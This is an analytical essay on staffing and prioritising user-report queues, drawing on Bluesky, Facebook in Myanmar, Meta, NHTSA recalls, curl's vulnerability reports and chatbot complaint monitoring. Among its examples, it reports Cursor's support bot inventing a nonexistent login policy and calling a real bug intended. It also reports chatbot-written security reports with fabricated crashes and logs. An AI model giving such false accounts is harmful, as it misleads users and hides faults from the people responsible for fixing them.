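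Reports per 1,000 monthly active users on Bluesky fell by 50.9% between January and December 2025. Bluesky suggests there may have been less bad content to report, and also points to fewer duplicate reports and to the staff it added in May to deal with bots and spam. All three explanations are plausible, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Reports of antisocial behaviour dropped by about 79% after Bluesky started hiding toxic replies behind an extra click. Bluesky takes this as a sign that people encounter much less toxicity, which is probably right. But the replies still exist, and users tend not to report what they haven't seen. If some of the hidden replies contain threats, Bluesky will now have to find more of those threats itself.

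### Too few readers of Burmese

The calculations so far use the number of incoming reports to measure the work to be done. That number was badly misleading in Myanmar, where Facebook grew very quickly in the years before the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya minority.

Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. That is about one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. The staffing and user figures come from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, which is based partly on messages among Facebook employees. Former reviewers told Reuters they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that the queue consisted mostly of posts users had reported. Facebook said it sets no quota. English-speaking staff in Manila also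 worked on content from Myanmar, and when they could not understand a post, they said so and left the problem to Facebook.

Reuters found that by June 2018 there were about 60 reviewers for 18 million users, or one for every 300,000. That was six times as many reviewers per user as in 2015, but the increase came after the violence.

Few people in Myanmar were reporting bad content in Burmese. In *Update on Myanmar*, Facebook product manager Su (2018) blames the reporting tools, users' unfamiliarity with the rules and a font problem. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese in a system called Zawgyi and could not properly show Facebook's help pages, which used the international standard, Unicode. Someone who saw a call for violence might have been unable to read the instructions for reporting it. A manager who set staffing by queue length would have concluded that Burmese needed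 very few reviewers.

The reports that did arrive often achieved nothing. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes United Nations investigators who tried to get Facebook to remove a post calling a human rights worker a "national traitor". Users had shared it more than 1,000 times, commenters called for the man's death, and he received death threats. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. Nobody answered their message to an official email address. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the investigators had found a personal contact at the company, but at least 16 copies were still online months afterwards.

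These four reports would have counted as handled in Facebook's queue statistics. The average wait can be short because staff are fast and competent, or because they close reports they do not understand.

Facebook commissioned an outside assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which concluded that before 2018 the company was not doing enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, agrees on the company's behalf and says that Facebook had by then hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers. Rapid hiring may have led to more mistakes. In Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, Victoire Rio of the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network describes a visible increase in mistakes in the third quarter of 2018 and points out that many reviewers in Ireland came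 from the diaspora and had often not lived in Myanmar since most of the country came online.

The company also began to depend less on complaints. At the end of 2017, it found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before a user reported it. That share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. Su explained that Facebook could not "rely on reports alone to catch bad content", however many reviewers it added.

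### The reviewers who went home in March 2020

Facebook's handling rate fell suddenly in March 2020, when the company sent its reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It relied more on automation until it could bring them back. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) gives the company's account of the results.

For some kinds of content, automation more than made up for the missing reviewers. Between the first and second quarters, the number of posts that Facebook acted on as hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which Rosen credits to better detection in English, Spanish and Burmese. Over the same period, action against suicide and self-injury content, which depends heavily on human judgment, fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Gizmodo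 puts the figure for the last quarter of 2019 at 5 million, but most of the drop from that level happened before the reviewers left, so the shutdown can't be its main cause.

The recovery is better evidence that the reviewers mattered. Instagram, which Facebook owns, acted on 277,400 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third, after many reviewers had returned, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). For child nudity and sexual exploitation, the number rose from 481,000 back to 1 million. Facebook's detection technology was also changing, and nobody knows how much of this content there was to find, but it is unlikely that both numbers rose so sharply by coincidence just as reviewers returned.

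The shortage also cut off complaints about Facebook's own mistakes. When software wrongly removes a harmless post, its author can report the error by appealing. The digital rights group EFF found that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020 and Facebook very few. Rosen says that people could still register their disagreement and that the company reviewed many of these cases.

In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million images as child nudity or exploitation and later restored 16,200 of them after successful appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half as many and restored ten. If its error rate stayed the same, roughly 8,000 wrongly removed images were never restored.

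In the first quarter, Facebook restored 199,200 items it had removed as terrorist content. In the second it restored 533,000, and appeals did not trigger these later restorations. EFF contrasts this with Instagram and concludes that appeals are essential. But the Facebook example seems to show that a company can sometimes find a large batch of its own mistakes without any complaint. The ten images on Instagram suggest that it can't count on doing so.

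Facebook also lost some of its ability to measure harm. It uses prevalence, the estimated share of content views that show something against the rules, which depends on people labeling samples. For the second quarter it could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity. A note in Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) attributes the limits on appeals and measurement to the same reduction in review capacity. So while automation was making more of the decisions, the company had fewer complaints and measurements to check them against.

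### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, while continuing to search for illegal and high-severity content itself. Meta explained in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that its systems were making too many mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals, or 100,000 to 200,000 per million, may have been wrong.

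Meta's results look good by its own measure. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Appeals also fell. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same. This is Meta's best argument, because if the abandoned removals had been protecting people, users should now be seeing much more harmful content.

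Social Media Today argued that Meta's mistaken removals were bound to fall because the company was removing far less content, and pointed to a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated that mistakes had halved.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave global figures for the first time, over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. This answers part of the criticism, since precision doesn't improve just because a company removes less. But it still means about one removal in ten was a mistake, which is within the range Meta estimated for December 2024, before the change. The 75% improvement applies to the United States, and Meta may have measured it differently,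 so the figures don't contradict each other, but they leave unclear how much precision has improved in the rest of the world.

Violent and graphic content is the main exception to the stable prevalence. On Facebook it made up 0.06–0.07% of views before the change and about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the last quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the figure had fallen from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, still more than double the starting level. Part of the increase may not be real, because retraining in the third quarter changed how Meta's reviewers labelled the samples.

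User reports did not keep removals at their earlier level after Meta cut back its own searching. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's global figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million, and the share that Meta found before a user report fell from 98% to between 71% and 81%. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, and the share found first fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%.

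Multiplying these figures shows that Meta made about 20 million fewer removals on its own initiative in the two categories combined. Removals that began with a user's report rose by between 80,000 and 400,000, at most about 2% of that drop. Users seem to have kept reporting much as before while automated removals fell.

This doesn't prove that 20 million harmful posts stayed up. By Meta's own estimate of its error rate, 2 to 5 million of the earlier removals were mistakes. Meta had also decided to allow more speech and to require more confidence before removing a post, so reviewers may have rejected reports they would once have upheld. But it is hard to believe that nobody needed any of the remaining posts removed, and a problem confined to one small country would barely change Meta's global prevalence figures.

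Human Rights Myanmar tested what happens when users do report. Over a year from August 2025 it found 232 Facebook posts it judged to be hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law. Within a month 57% had disappeared, whether because of Meta's software, other users' reports or deletion by the people who posted them. The group reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook accepted 3% of the reports, rejected 89% and never decided the other 8%. On appeal it accepted another 15%.

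These posts had already survived for a month, so they were probably harder cases than average, and Facebook may have disagreed with the group's reading of them. The timing is harder to explain. The median decision took four days, and most rejections came exactly 96 or exactly 120 hours after the report, while acceptances came at scattered times. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, to stop the backlog from growing, but it can't rule out innocent causes such as batch processing. By Little's law, limiting the wait also limits the backlog, so automatic rejection would make the queue look healthy no matter how few reports anyone read.

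Meta plans to reduce the human share of this work further. It already uses large language models to remove items from review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule, and it expects to handle more reports with less human review over the next few years. That would raise the handling rate far more cheaply than hiring. Meta could repeat Bluesky's experience with false positives if the models perform poorly in languages such as Burmese, and its published averages don't break precision down by language.

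### Queues for private conversations

The same arithmetic of waiting applies to a chatbot company, but each dangerous output is less likely to be reported. A social media post has many witnesses, so even if only 1 in 100 viewers would report a dangerous one, somebody almost certainly will once 1,000 people have seen it. A dangerous chatbot answer usually has one reader, so at the same reporting rate there is a 99% chance that the company receives no report. Posts can also gain more witnesses as a social network grows, while a chatbot conversation still usually has one reader even when the product has a billion users.

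Bluesky's private messages are the nearest equivalent to chatbot conversations in these figures. In 2024 they accounted for 17,700 reports, or 0.3% of the total. For 2025, Bluesky gives a total of 134,951 private-message reports in one place, but its breakdown by category adds up to 47,221, so the share was either 1.4% or 0.5%. These shares are not reporting rates, and the recipient of an abusive message has a stronger reason to complain than most chatbot users, because another person is attacking or cheating them.

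If a chatbot with 800 million users drew reports at Bluesky's 2025 rate of 0.24 per user, it would receive about 526,000 a day and need about 2,300 reviewers, assuming each report took 90 seconds. Long conversations take longer to judge than posts, and at five minutes per report the company would need nearly 7,700 reviewers. The actual number of reports is probably much lower, since OpenAI says it receives millions of support requests a year for all purposes, and this example implies more than 190 million reports. A smaller queue costs less to staff, but as in Myanmar, it is a poor measure of how much harm there is.

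Resolving a report also does less to prevent further reports at a chatbot company than at a social network. Once Bluesky removes a scam post, people stop seeing and reporting it, but closing one user's complaint about a faulty model doesn't stop the model from giving bad answers to others. If a fault produces 200 complaints a day and engineers take 30 days to repair it, staff will handle 6,000 complaints about it. Halving the repair time would save them as much work as halving the time they spend on each complaint, and fewer users would get bad answers.

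A chatbot company that followed Meta and waited for reports would be taking a bigger risk than Meta did. Bystanders can see and report public posts on Meta's platforms, yet reports replaced at most a few per cent of the removals Meta stopped making on its own. In a private chatbot conversation, the only person who could complain about an answer is often the user who has just been convinced by it.

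## Sorting reports and staffing the desk

Reviewing the oldest open report first is simple and looks fair, but it leaves a report of dangerous medical advice waiting behind every earlier complaint about a bad joke.

### Choosing what to read next

A better rule favours the reports where an hour of staff time prevents the most harm:

priority = probability that the report is true × severity × share of the harm that each hour of delay adds ÷ handling time

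The first three terms give the expected harm per hour of waiting. Dividing by the handling time moves quick reports up the queue, because a slow report delays every report behind it.

Suppose a single reviewer starts work with these four invented reports, which arrived overnight in this order. The severity scores are arbitrary points.

| Report | Probability true | Severity | Harm added per hour | Handling time | Priority |
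|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses to translate a recipe containing rum | 90% | 1 | 1% | 5 minutes | 0.1 |
| An anonymous message claims that a trick prompt produces instructions for a poison | 20% | 500 | 1% | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| A pharmacist says that since yesterday's update the chatbot tells patients to stop heart medicine at once | 60% | 200 | 5% | 30 minutes | 12 |
| A pupil reports a public link to a fake nude image of a classmate | 90% | 50 | 10% | 5 minutes | 54 |

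For the pharmacist's report, the expected harm per hour is 0.6 × 200 × 5% = 6 points, and dividing by half an hour gives 12. The total expected harm under each way of working is the sum of the four reports' hourly harm, each multiplied by the time until the reviewer has dealt with that report.

| Order of work | Image dealt with after | Pharmacist's report dealt with after | Expected harm from delay |
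|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 35 min | 29.6 points |
| Most severe first | 2 h 35 min | 2 h 30 min | 28.6 points |
| Highest priority first | 5 min | 35 min | 6.5 points |

Ranking by severity alone barely helps. The poison report is the most severe of the four, but it is doubtful and slow to check, and delay adds only slightly to the harm.

The priority rule minimises total harm as long as harm builds up steadily and one person works through a fixed list. If two neighbouring reports swap places, the one that moves back waits longer by the other's handling time, and the one that moves forward waits less by the first one's handling time. The swap reduces total harm only if the report moving forward has the higher priority, so no swap can improve a list that runs from highest to lowest priority.

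These assumptions don't hold in real queues. Some harm comes all at once, as when a user threatens to act tonight, and a report like that should go straight to someone on call without a score. The recipe complaint may never reach the front if more urgent reports keep arriving, so a team might reserve an hour a day for its oldest reports. Someone also has to guess the probabilities before reading the whole report. A ten-minute test of the trick prompt would settle much of the doubt about the poison, so it shouldn't wait until the reviewer has two free hours.

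### How Ozone moves a report

Bluesky's moderators use Ozone, an open-source tool that other operators can also run. Ozone used to organise reports by account or post, which made it hard for a team to divide up a queue or trace how a report led to a decision. *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026), from the project behind AT Protocol, the open standard Bluesky runs on, describes a new version in which every report is a case with its own history.

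Senior staff set up queues for particular reasons for reporting and particular kinds of subject, such as spam reports about accounts, and fixed rules send each incoming report to the matching queue. Moderators see a list with the reporter's comment, a priority score, the account's previous strikes and the number of other reports about the same subject, but they can sort the list only by date. A team that wants to follow the priority rule would have to approximate it, for example by giving urgent kinds of report their own queue and staffing that queue first.

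When a moderator opens a report in Ozone, colleagues can see that someone is looking at it, and clicking "Assign to me" shows that the moderator has taken it on. The moderator can then label the content, take it down, close the report without action or escalate it to senior staff with a note. After acting, the moderator can close only that report, every report about the same subject, or only reports of certain types. Closing by type matters when thirty people have reported an account for spam and one has reported it for threatening a child, because closing every report after dealing with the spam would leave the threat unaddressed. Ozone logs each step with a name, a time and any notes, and marks which steps were automated. Staff can reopen closed cases.

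In Ozone, staff with the triage role can assign, escalate, annotate and close reports, but they can't label content or take it down. A new recruit in this role can't wrongly remove a post but can wrongly close a report of real danger, which is the worse mistake for a safety desk. An AI company copying the design might let triage staff close only billing questions and duplicates on their own, and require a second person's approval to close any report involving harm.

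AT Protocol gives no measurements of whether the new workflow makes decisions faster or better, and the workflow was still in beta in May 2026. Its statistics for managers include each moderator's average handling time, which could encourage hasty closures if managers reward speed. The workflow's routing also depends on the reason the reporter selects, and many Bluesky users have picked the urgent category for unrelated complaints.

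### One screener for 330 car complaints a day

Car safety is a well-measured example of what happens when too few people sort complaints. American drivers can report suspected defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its defects office decides which to investigate, and an investigation can lead to a recall.

In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling 8.7 million cars because a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering and airbags. The Department of Transportation's (DOT) internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined what NHTSA had done with the warnings. Its report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), links the switch to more than 110 deaths.

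One employee did the first reading of every complaint. Nearly 78,000 arrived in 2014, or about 330 each working day, and the screener spent roughly half the day on other duties. If the other half was four hours, the screener had 44 seconds per complaint. The screener forwarded about 10% to eight advanced screeners, and nothing ensured that anyone looked at the rest again.

From early 2013 until GM's recall, the office received 926 complaints about the recalled cars, and the screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, less than a third of the usual rate. The other 899 were not necessarily all missed warnings, since people complain about everything from paint to gearboxes, but such a low rate is hard to defend.

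A second first-line screener alone would not have fixed the problem. Eleven of the 27 forwarded complaints alleged that front airbags had failed to deploy. The advanced screeners set them all aside because they saw no trend worth acting on or only a "minimal hazard". Three screeners assigned to airbags had no training in them, and staff did not properly understand when the airbags in these cars were supposed to deploy.

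Wrong labels and missing details made complaints harder to sort. The first screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part and that a quarter gave too little detail to show whether there was a safety problem. NHTSA's contractors could also mislabel a clear complaint. In September 2003 a driver reported that the engine of a Saturn Ion had cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, and the contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. A chatbot user who has to choose between "inaccurate", "unsafe" and "other" will probably label a problem no more accurately than a car owner choosing from 18 groups of parts.

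The office also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and in 2011 and 2012 about 70% of them did. This preference discouraged screeners from raising anything their managers might reject. One screener did not propose investigating a defect that made a car's bonnet fly open on the road, because earlier proposals about bonnet latches had not led to investigations. A safety desk is probably escalating too few cases if nearly all the ones it escalates turn out to be real.

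NHTSA made many changes after the audit, including a training plan, a six-week limit for deciding whether to investigate, and matrices that combine how often a problem occurs with how dangerous it is (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). The matrices amount to a simpler version of the priority rule. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the division responsible for each manufacturer now reads complaints about that manufacturer's cars every day. In 2019, 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further review. The old figure of 10% may not measure quite the same thing, but the new system clearly sends a far larger share of complaints to further review.

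The delays then appeared at the investigation stage. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that staff in the main divisions had grown from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, but 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for 617 days on average. Staff had also left the priority score blank on 41% of the office's records on possible defects, including some that alleged fires and fuel leaks, so those records could not be ranked.

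### Safety desks, specialists and vetted reporters

An AI company could send every report of possible harm to a separate safety desk, so that these reports don't get lost in a surge of billing questions. The published evidence for this is indirect. Bluesky's experience with its urgent category suggests that a separate route soon fills with ordinary complaints if anyone can choose it. At NHTSA, the first screener kept an informal list of problems to always forward, including most airbag failures, but many of those reports still led to no action because the next readers lacked the training to assess them. A safety desk therefore needs someone to screen incoming reports and move misfiled ones in both directions, and staff who understand the harm to assess the reports it keeps.

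That is an argument for specialists in medicine, child safety or a language such as Burmese, which Facebook's reviewers in Manila could not read. But specialists can overlook what falls outside their field. In February 2010 two NHTSA employees reviewed a special investigation of a Chevrolet Cobalt crash in which the airbags had failed, but neither reported the results. One later explained that screening for safety issues was not part of the job, and the other would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control. NHTSA has since organised its divisions by manufacturer, so that one team sees all of a car's problems. A chatbot company could similarly put one person in charge of all complaints about a new model, alongside its specialists in particular harms.

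Better data supports giving priority to vetted reporters, which are organisations whose reports a platform has agreed to trust more than an ordinary user's. The European Union has tested how platforms treat them under its code of conduct on illegal hate speech. In each test, expert groups report posts for about six weeks and record what happens. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* explains that the groups first report a post as if they were regular users, then report it again through the trusted channel if the company ignores the first report.

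In the 2022 round, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices, 869 of them through trusted channels. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for trusted channels than for ordinary ones, up from a gap of 13.5 points a year earlier. The overall removal rate was 63.6%. If that average gives every notice equal weight, platforms removed about 58% of notices sent through ordinary channels and 83% of those sent through trusted ones.

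This shows that the trusted channel helps and that the ordinary one works badly. Expert organisations sent both sets of notices, so the difference can't simply be due to better reporters. But these groups often used the trusted channel for posts that had stayed online after a first notice went unanswered, so some of the benefit may come from asking twice. Even so, an ordinary user who reported one of those posts once would have seen nothing happen.

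Vetted reporters also make mistakes, or at least disagree with the platforms. Facebook disputed 15.5% of the notices it received in 2022. In the late 2025 round, every platform that received notices, except X, classed a significant share of them as disputed or as errors, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). Many of the errors seem to have come from groups using the wrong reporting channel. The Commission warns against comparing these results with earlier rounds because the method changed.

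For a chatbot, the natural candidates for vetted status are poison centres, crisis lines, psychiatric wards and researchers who test models. They see the consequences of bad answers, and their reports would include more of the details that engineers need. They can't monitor private conversations the way groups that track hate speech monitor public posts, so they would hear only about cases where somebody came to them. Handling their reports first would also delay other reports unless the company added staff. The company could limit that delay by checking how often each group's reports prove correct and using that rate as the first term of the formula, instead of always putting the group's reports first.

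There is less evidence on contractors hired for a surge. Bluesky, for example, hasn't published how accurate its outside moderators were. The case of the contractors who filed an ignition fault under headlights suggests giving temporary staff only tasks where mistakes are easy to spot. Ozone's triage role would suit them, as long as they can't close reports of harm.

### AI agents as first readers

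Since hiring is slow, AI companies increasingly have software read reports first. An AI agent in customer support is a language model with access to some of the company's systems. It reads the message, looks up the account, searches the help pages and chooses a category. Then it answers, takes an action such as issuing a refund, or passes the case to a person. It works at any hour and in many languages, and it doesn't tire when the queue is long.

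Sorting reports with software can greatly reduce the time staff spend reading them. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a week and 100 describe dangerous behaviour by the model. Software that picks out 95% of the dangerous reports and wrongly picks out 5% of the others will send staff 590 reports, 95 of them dangerous. At 90 seconds each, staff need about 15 hours to read them, instead of 250 hours to read all 10,000. But if the software closes every report it doesn't pick out, nobody reads the other five dangerous ones.

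OpenAI has built much of its support around such agents. In a September 2025 account, it says that requests multiply every year and that support staff now do more than answer messages. When they notice a new pattern, they can propose and deploy a classifier, software that sorts messages by type. They also build small automations, sometimes within days. The test cases they pick out run continuously on live support, and other classifiers check answers for tone, correctness and adherence to policy. Engineers can replay each step an agent took.

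Parts of this would be very useful for safety. An employee who reads two similar complaints about medicines on Monday could have a classifier looking for more by Wednesday. But OpenAI's account is about service. It doesn't explain how the system recognises a report of harm, when an agent must hand a case to a person, or which team then receives it, and it gives no error rates. It quotes one engineer as saying "we know when the model shouldn't answer" but doesn't describe how they know. A classifier for tone would rate a polite reply highly even if that reply closed a report of dangerous advice.

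A complaint from April 2026 suggests that the handover to people doesn't always work. Vladimir Iglovikov, who maintains a popular open-source image library, received an email from OpenAI granting six months of ChatGPT Pro, but the activation button showed the offer as unavailable. *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, by Iglovikov, reproduces the correspondence that followed. Four replies signed "Mayumi" explained the programme in general terms, but none established whether the account had the benefit. Iglovikov asked for the case to go to the responsible team, and the last reply didn't address the request.

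Iglovikov believes the replies came from software, partly because one said "this is automatically reviewed by our system". In context, that sentence could refer to the application rather than the support message, and people working from templates can write similar replies. The case is also only one person's dispute about a promotion. But a user who reported a dangerous answer and got four replies like these would be no more likely to reach someone who could act.

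Support software can also give customers wrong answers. In April 2025, customers of the coding assistant Cursor were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a bot called "Sam" told customers who wrote to support that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. No such policy existed, although the email, according to eWeek, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". After the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News and some customers cancelled, co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

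Cursor's bot did more damage than an unhelpful reply would have. Customers had reported a real fault, and the bot told them it was intended, which gave them a reason to stop reporting it and gave the company a reason to close the ticket. People found out that the bot was wrong because many developers had the same problem and discussed it in public. If a support bot told the pharmacist that the new advice on heart medicine was intended, the pharmacist might have nobody to discuss it with who had seen the same problem.

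An agent can do less harm if it is allowed to raise a report's priority but not lower it. It could sort, translate, summarise and group reports, and answer billing questions by itself, but only a person could close a report that mentions harm or tell a user that the model's behaviour was intended. This would reduce the saving, because staff would have to read more false alarms.

Someone should also regularly reread a random sample of the reports that staff and software have closed. This is a good way to detect that triage has broken down, though a poor way to find any particular report that was wrongly closed. In the example, one person could reread a weekly sample of 300 closed reports in about a day. The sample would have only a 15% chance of including any of the five dangerous reports that the software missed. But if a change to the software cut the share of dangerous reports it catches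 from 95% to 50%, the sample would have an 80% chance of including at least one miss in the first week.

A breakdown at NHTSA shows how long a problem can last without such checks. In 2012 GM began sending its technical reports as .docx files, which NHTSA's filtering software could not read. Over the next year and a half, GM sent 13 reports that may have concerned the ignition switch. NHTSA staff reviewed only one of them before the recall, and they didn't notice the software problem until afterwards. When NHTSA audited screeners' notes on complaints, it found that about half were wrong or lacked critical information.

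### False reports and machine-written ones

Users can file mistaken reports in good faith, but a group can also agree to send the same complaint knowing it is false, hoping the company will treat the number of complaints as evidence. On a social network, the group usually wants someone's account suspended, while with a chatbot it might want to change an answer about an election.

The number of reports is evidence of a fault only if the reports are independent. Suppose that before anyone complains, the chance of a fault is 20%, and that a complaint is twice as likely if the fault is real. Each independent report then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 4. Five reports raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Five hundred copies of one template count as a single report and raise the probability only to 33%.

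Copied wording, newly created accounts and a burst of reports just after a public appeal all suggest coordination, but they can also follow a true warning that has gone viral. It is therefore safer to check the claim once than to discard the whole batch. Chatbot companies can check more easily because an in-app flag can include the conversation, which shows staff whether the model produced the answer. Outsiders who write in without a transcript are harder to verify and easier to impersonate.

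Machine-written reports can strain a complaint desk even when nobody coordinates them. The open-source project curl, whose software for transferring data over the internet has perhaps 30 billion installations, has documented this problem unusually well. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its security team of seven was receiving three or four reports of possible vulnerabilities a week in September 2025. Someone usually gave a first response within an hour, but assessing a report took several people anywhere from hours to days.

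Curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, and by 2025 people were using chatbots to apply for them. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides from an October 2026 talk, shows a report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging tool's log was made up. The technology news site LWN describes the defences Stenberg tried. A form asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four honest answers. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

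The invented reports went away, but the workload grew. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the flood of invented reports. Ending the rewards may have driven off some opportunists, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools. People were still using AI to write the reports, but the AI had become good at finding real bugs.

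On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years before, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. On several days in October, it received about ten. If each report takes four hours of work, ten a day take 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for seven people. A detailed and mostly correct report takes longer to assess than an invented crash, which somebody can dismiss quickly after trying to reproduce it. So curl's backlog problem got worse even though the precision of its reports improved.

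Nearly all the genuine findings were minor. In May, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) noted that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. AI tools are still poor at judging severity, though so are human reporters, as Stenberg points out in *ignore the slop* (2026). In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs and curl had asked to join sent a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report proposed a fix that would have created the weakness it warned about. Scanners like this one find real faults, but a person still has to decide which of them matter.

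Curl has responded by splitting reports by severity. Since 26 October 2026, only reports of high or critical severity go to the private security team. Reporters must file the rest in public, where volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly rate over 90% of past submissions below high severity. He is not worried that reporters will file a serious problem as a minor one, because researchers practically never understate their findings.

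That reasoning fails for ordinary users. A security researcher gains prestige from a critical finding, but the owner of a crashed Chevrolet Cobalt told NHTSA in 2005 only that the car was destroyed, one person was hurt and the airbags did not deploy. If a chatbot company let users set the severity, some would exaggerate to get attention, and others would understate a problem because they didn't understand what they had seen. The company also couldn't publish minor complaints that contain private conversations.

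Filtering out machine-written reports would be a mistake for a chatbot company too. Curl asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, which is reasonable for programmers. But many chatbot users will ask a chatbot to help them complain, especially if they are ill or writing in a second language, and one of the most disturbing complaints to the FTC seems to have been written that way. It makes more sense to ask for the conversation the complaint is about, which is evidence no matter who wrote the complaint.

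AI companies could more easily copy limits on each sender. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not the contributor uses AI, as Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explains. An AI company could cap the number of reports from one account that staff will consider at once, with a higher cap for vetted reporters and no cap for emergencies. Someone who sent 500 reports overnight would then mostly delay their own reports.

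## Finding a pattern across many reports

Twelve similar complaints in one day may indicate a fault in the model, or may be nothing unusual. To tell which, a company has to know how many such complaints it usually gets in a day.

### Too many complaints in one day

Suppose a chatbot can work with files on its users' computers, and the company gets an average of 4 complaints a day about deleted files. Some days bring 2 and others 7, even when nothing has changed. If people complain independently and at a steady average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which

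chance of exactly *k* complaints = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

where *m* is the average and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. With an average of 4, the chances of 12, 13, 14 and every higher number add up to 0.09%, or about 1 day in 1,000. A company that investigates whenever it gets 12 or more complaints will have a false alarm about once in three years.

How quickly this alarm catches a real fault depends on how many extra complaints the fault causes.

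| True average per day | Chance of 12 or more on a given day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 0.09% | 3 years |
| 6 | 2% | 50 days |
| 8 | 11% | 9 days |
| 12 | 54% | 2 days |

A fault that triples complaints sets off the alarm almost at once, but one that raises them by half can go undetected for weeks. A lower threshold would catch the smaller fault sooner but cause more false alarms, and there are more of these when a company tracks many kinds of complaint. With 200 categories that each average 4 complaints a day, even a threshold of 12 gives a false alarm every five or six days.

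A running total is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each day the company adds the number of complaints minus 5, and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by 1 a day. If the average rises to 6 complaints a day, the total tends to grow by 1 a day. An alarm set at 12 would go off falsely about as rarely as the daily test, but would catch the rise to 6 in about two weeks instead of seven.

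Both methods can miss a slow change if the company keeps updating its baseline. Complaints that grow by 2% a week nearly triple in a year, but a typical day's count is only about 4% above the daily average for the previous four weeks. The company should therefore also compare today's complaints with those from before the last big change to the model.

Rapid growth causes the opposite problem. If the number of users doubles, complaints go from 4 to 8 a day and the alarm goes off about every nine days, even though the model hasn't changed. Dividing complaints by the number of conversations fixes this, unless the new users use the product differently. Publicity is harder to correct for. A widely shared post about deleted files might bring in 30 complaints in a day, most of them about incidents from earlier months, so it helps to record when each incident happened as well as when the complaint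 arrived.

### Too large a share of the complaints

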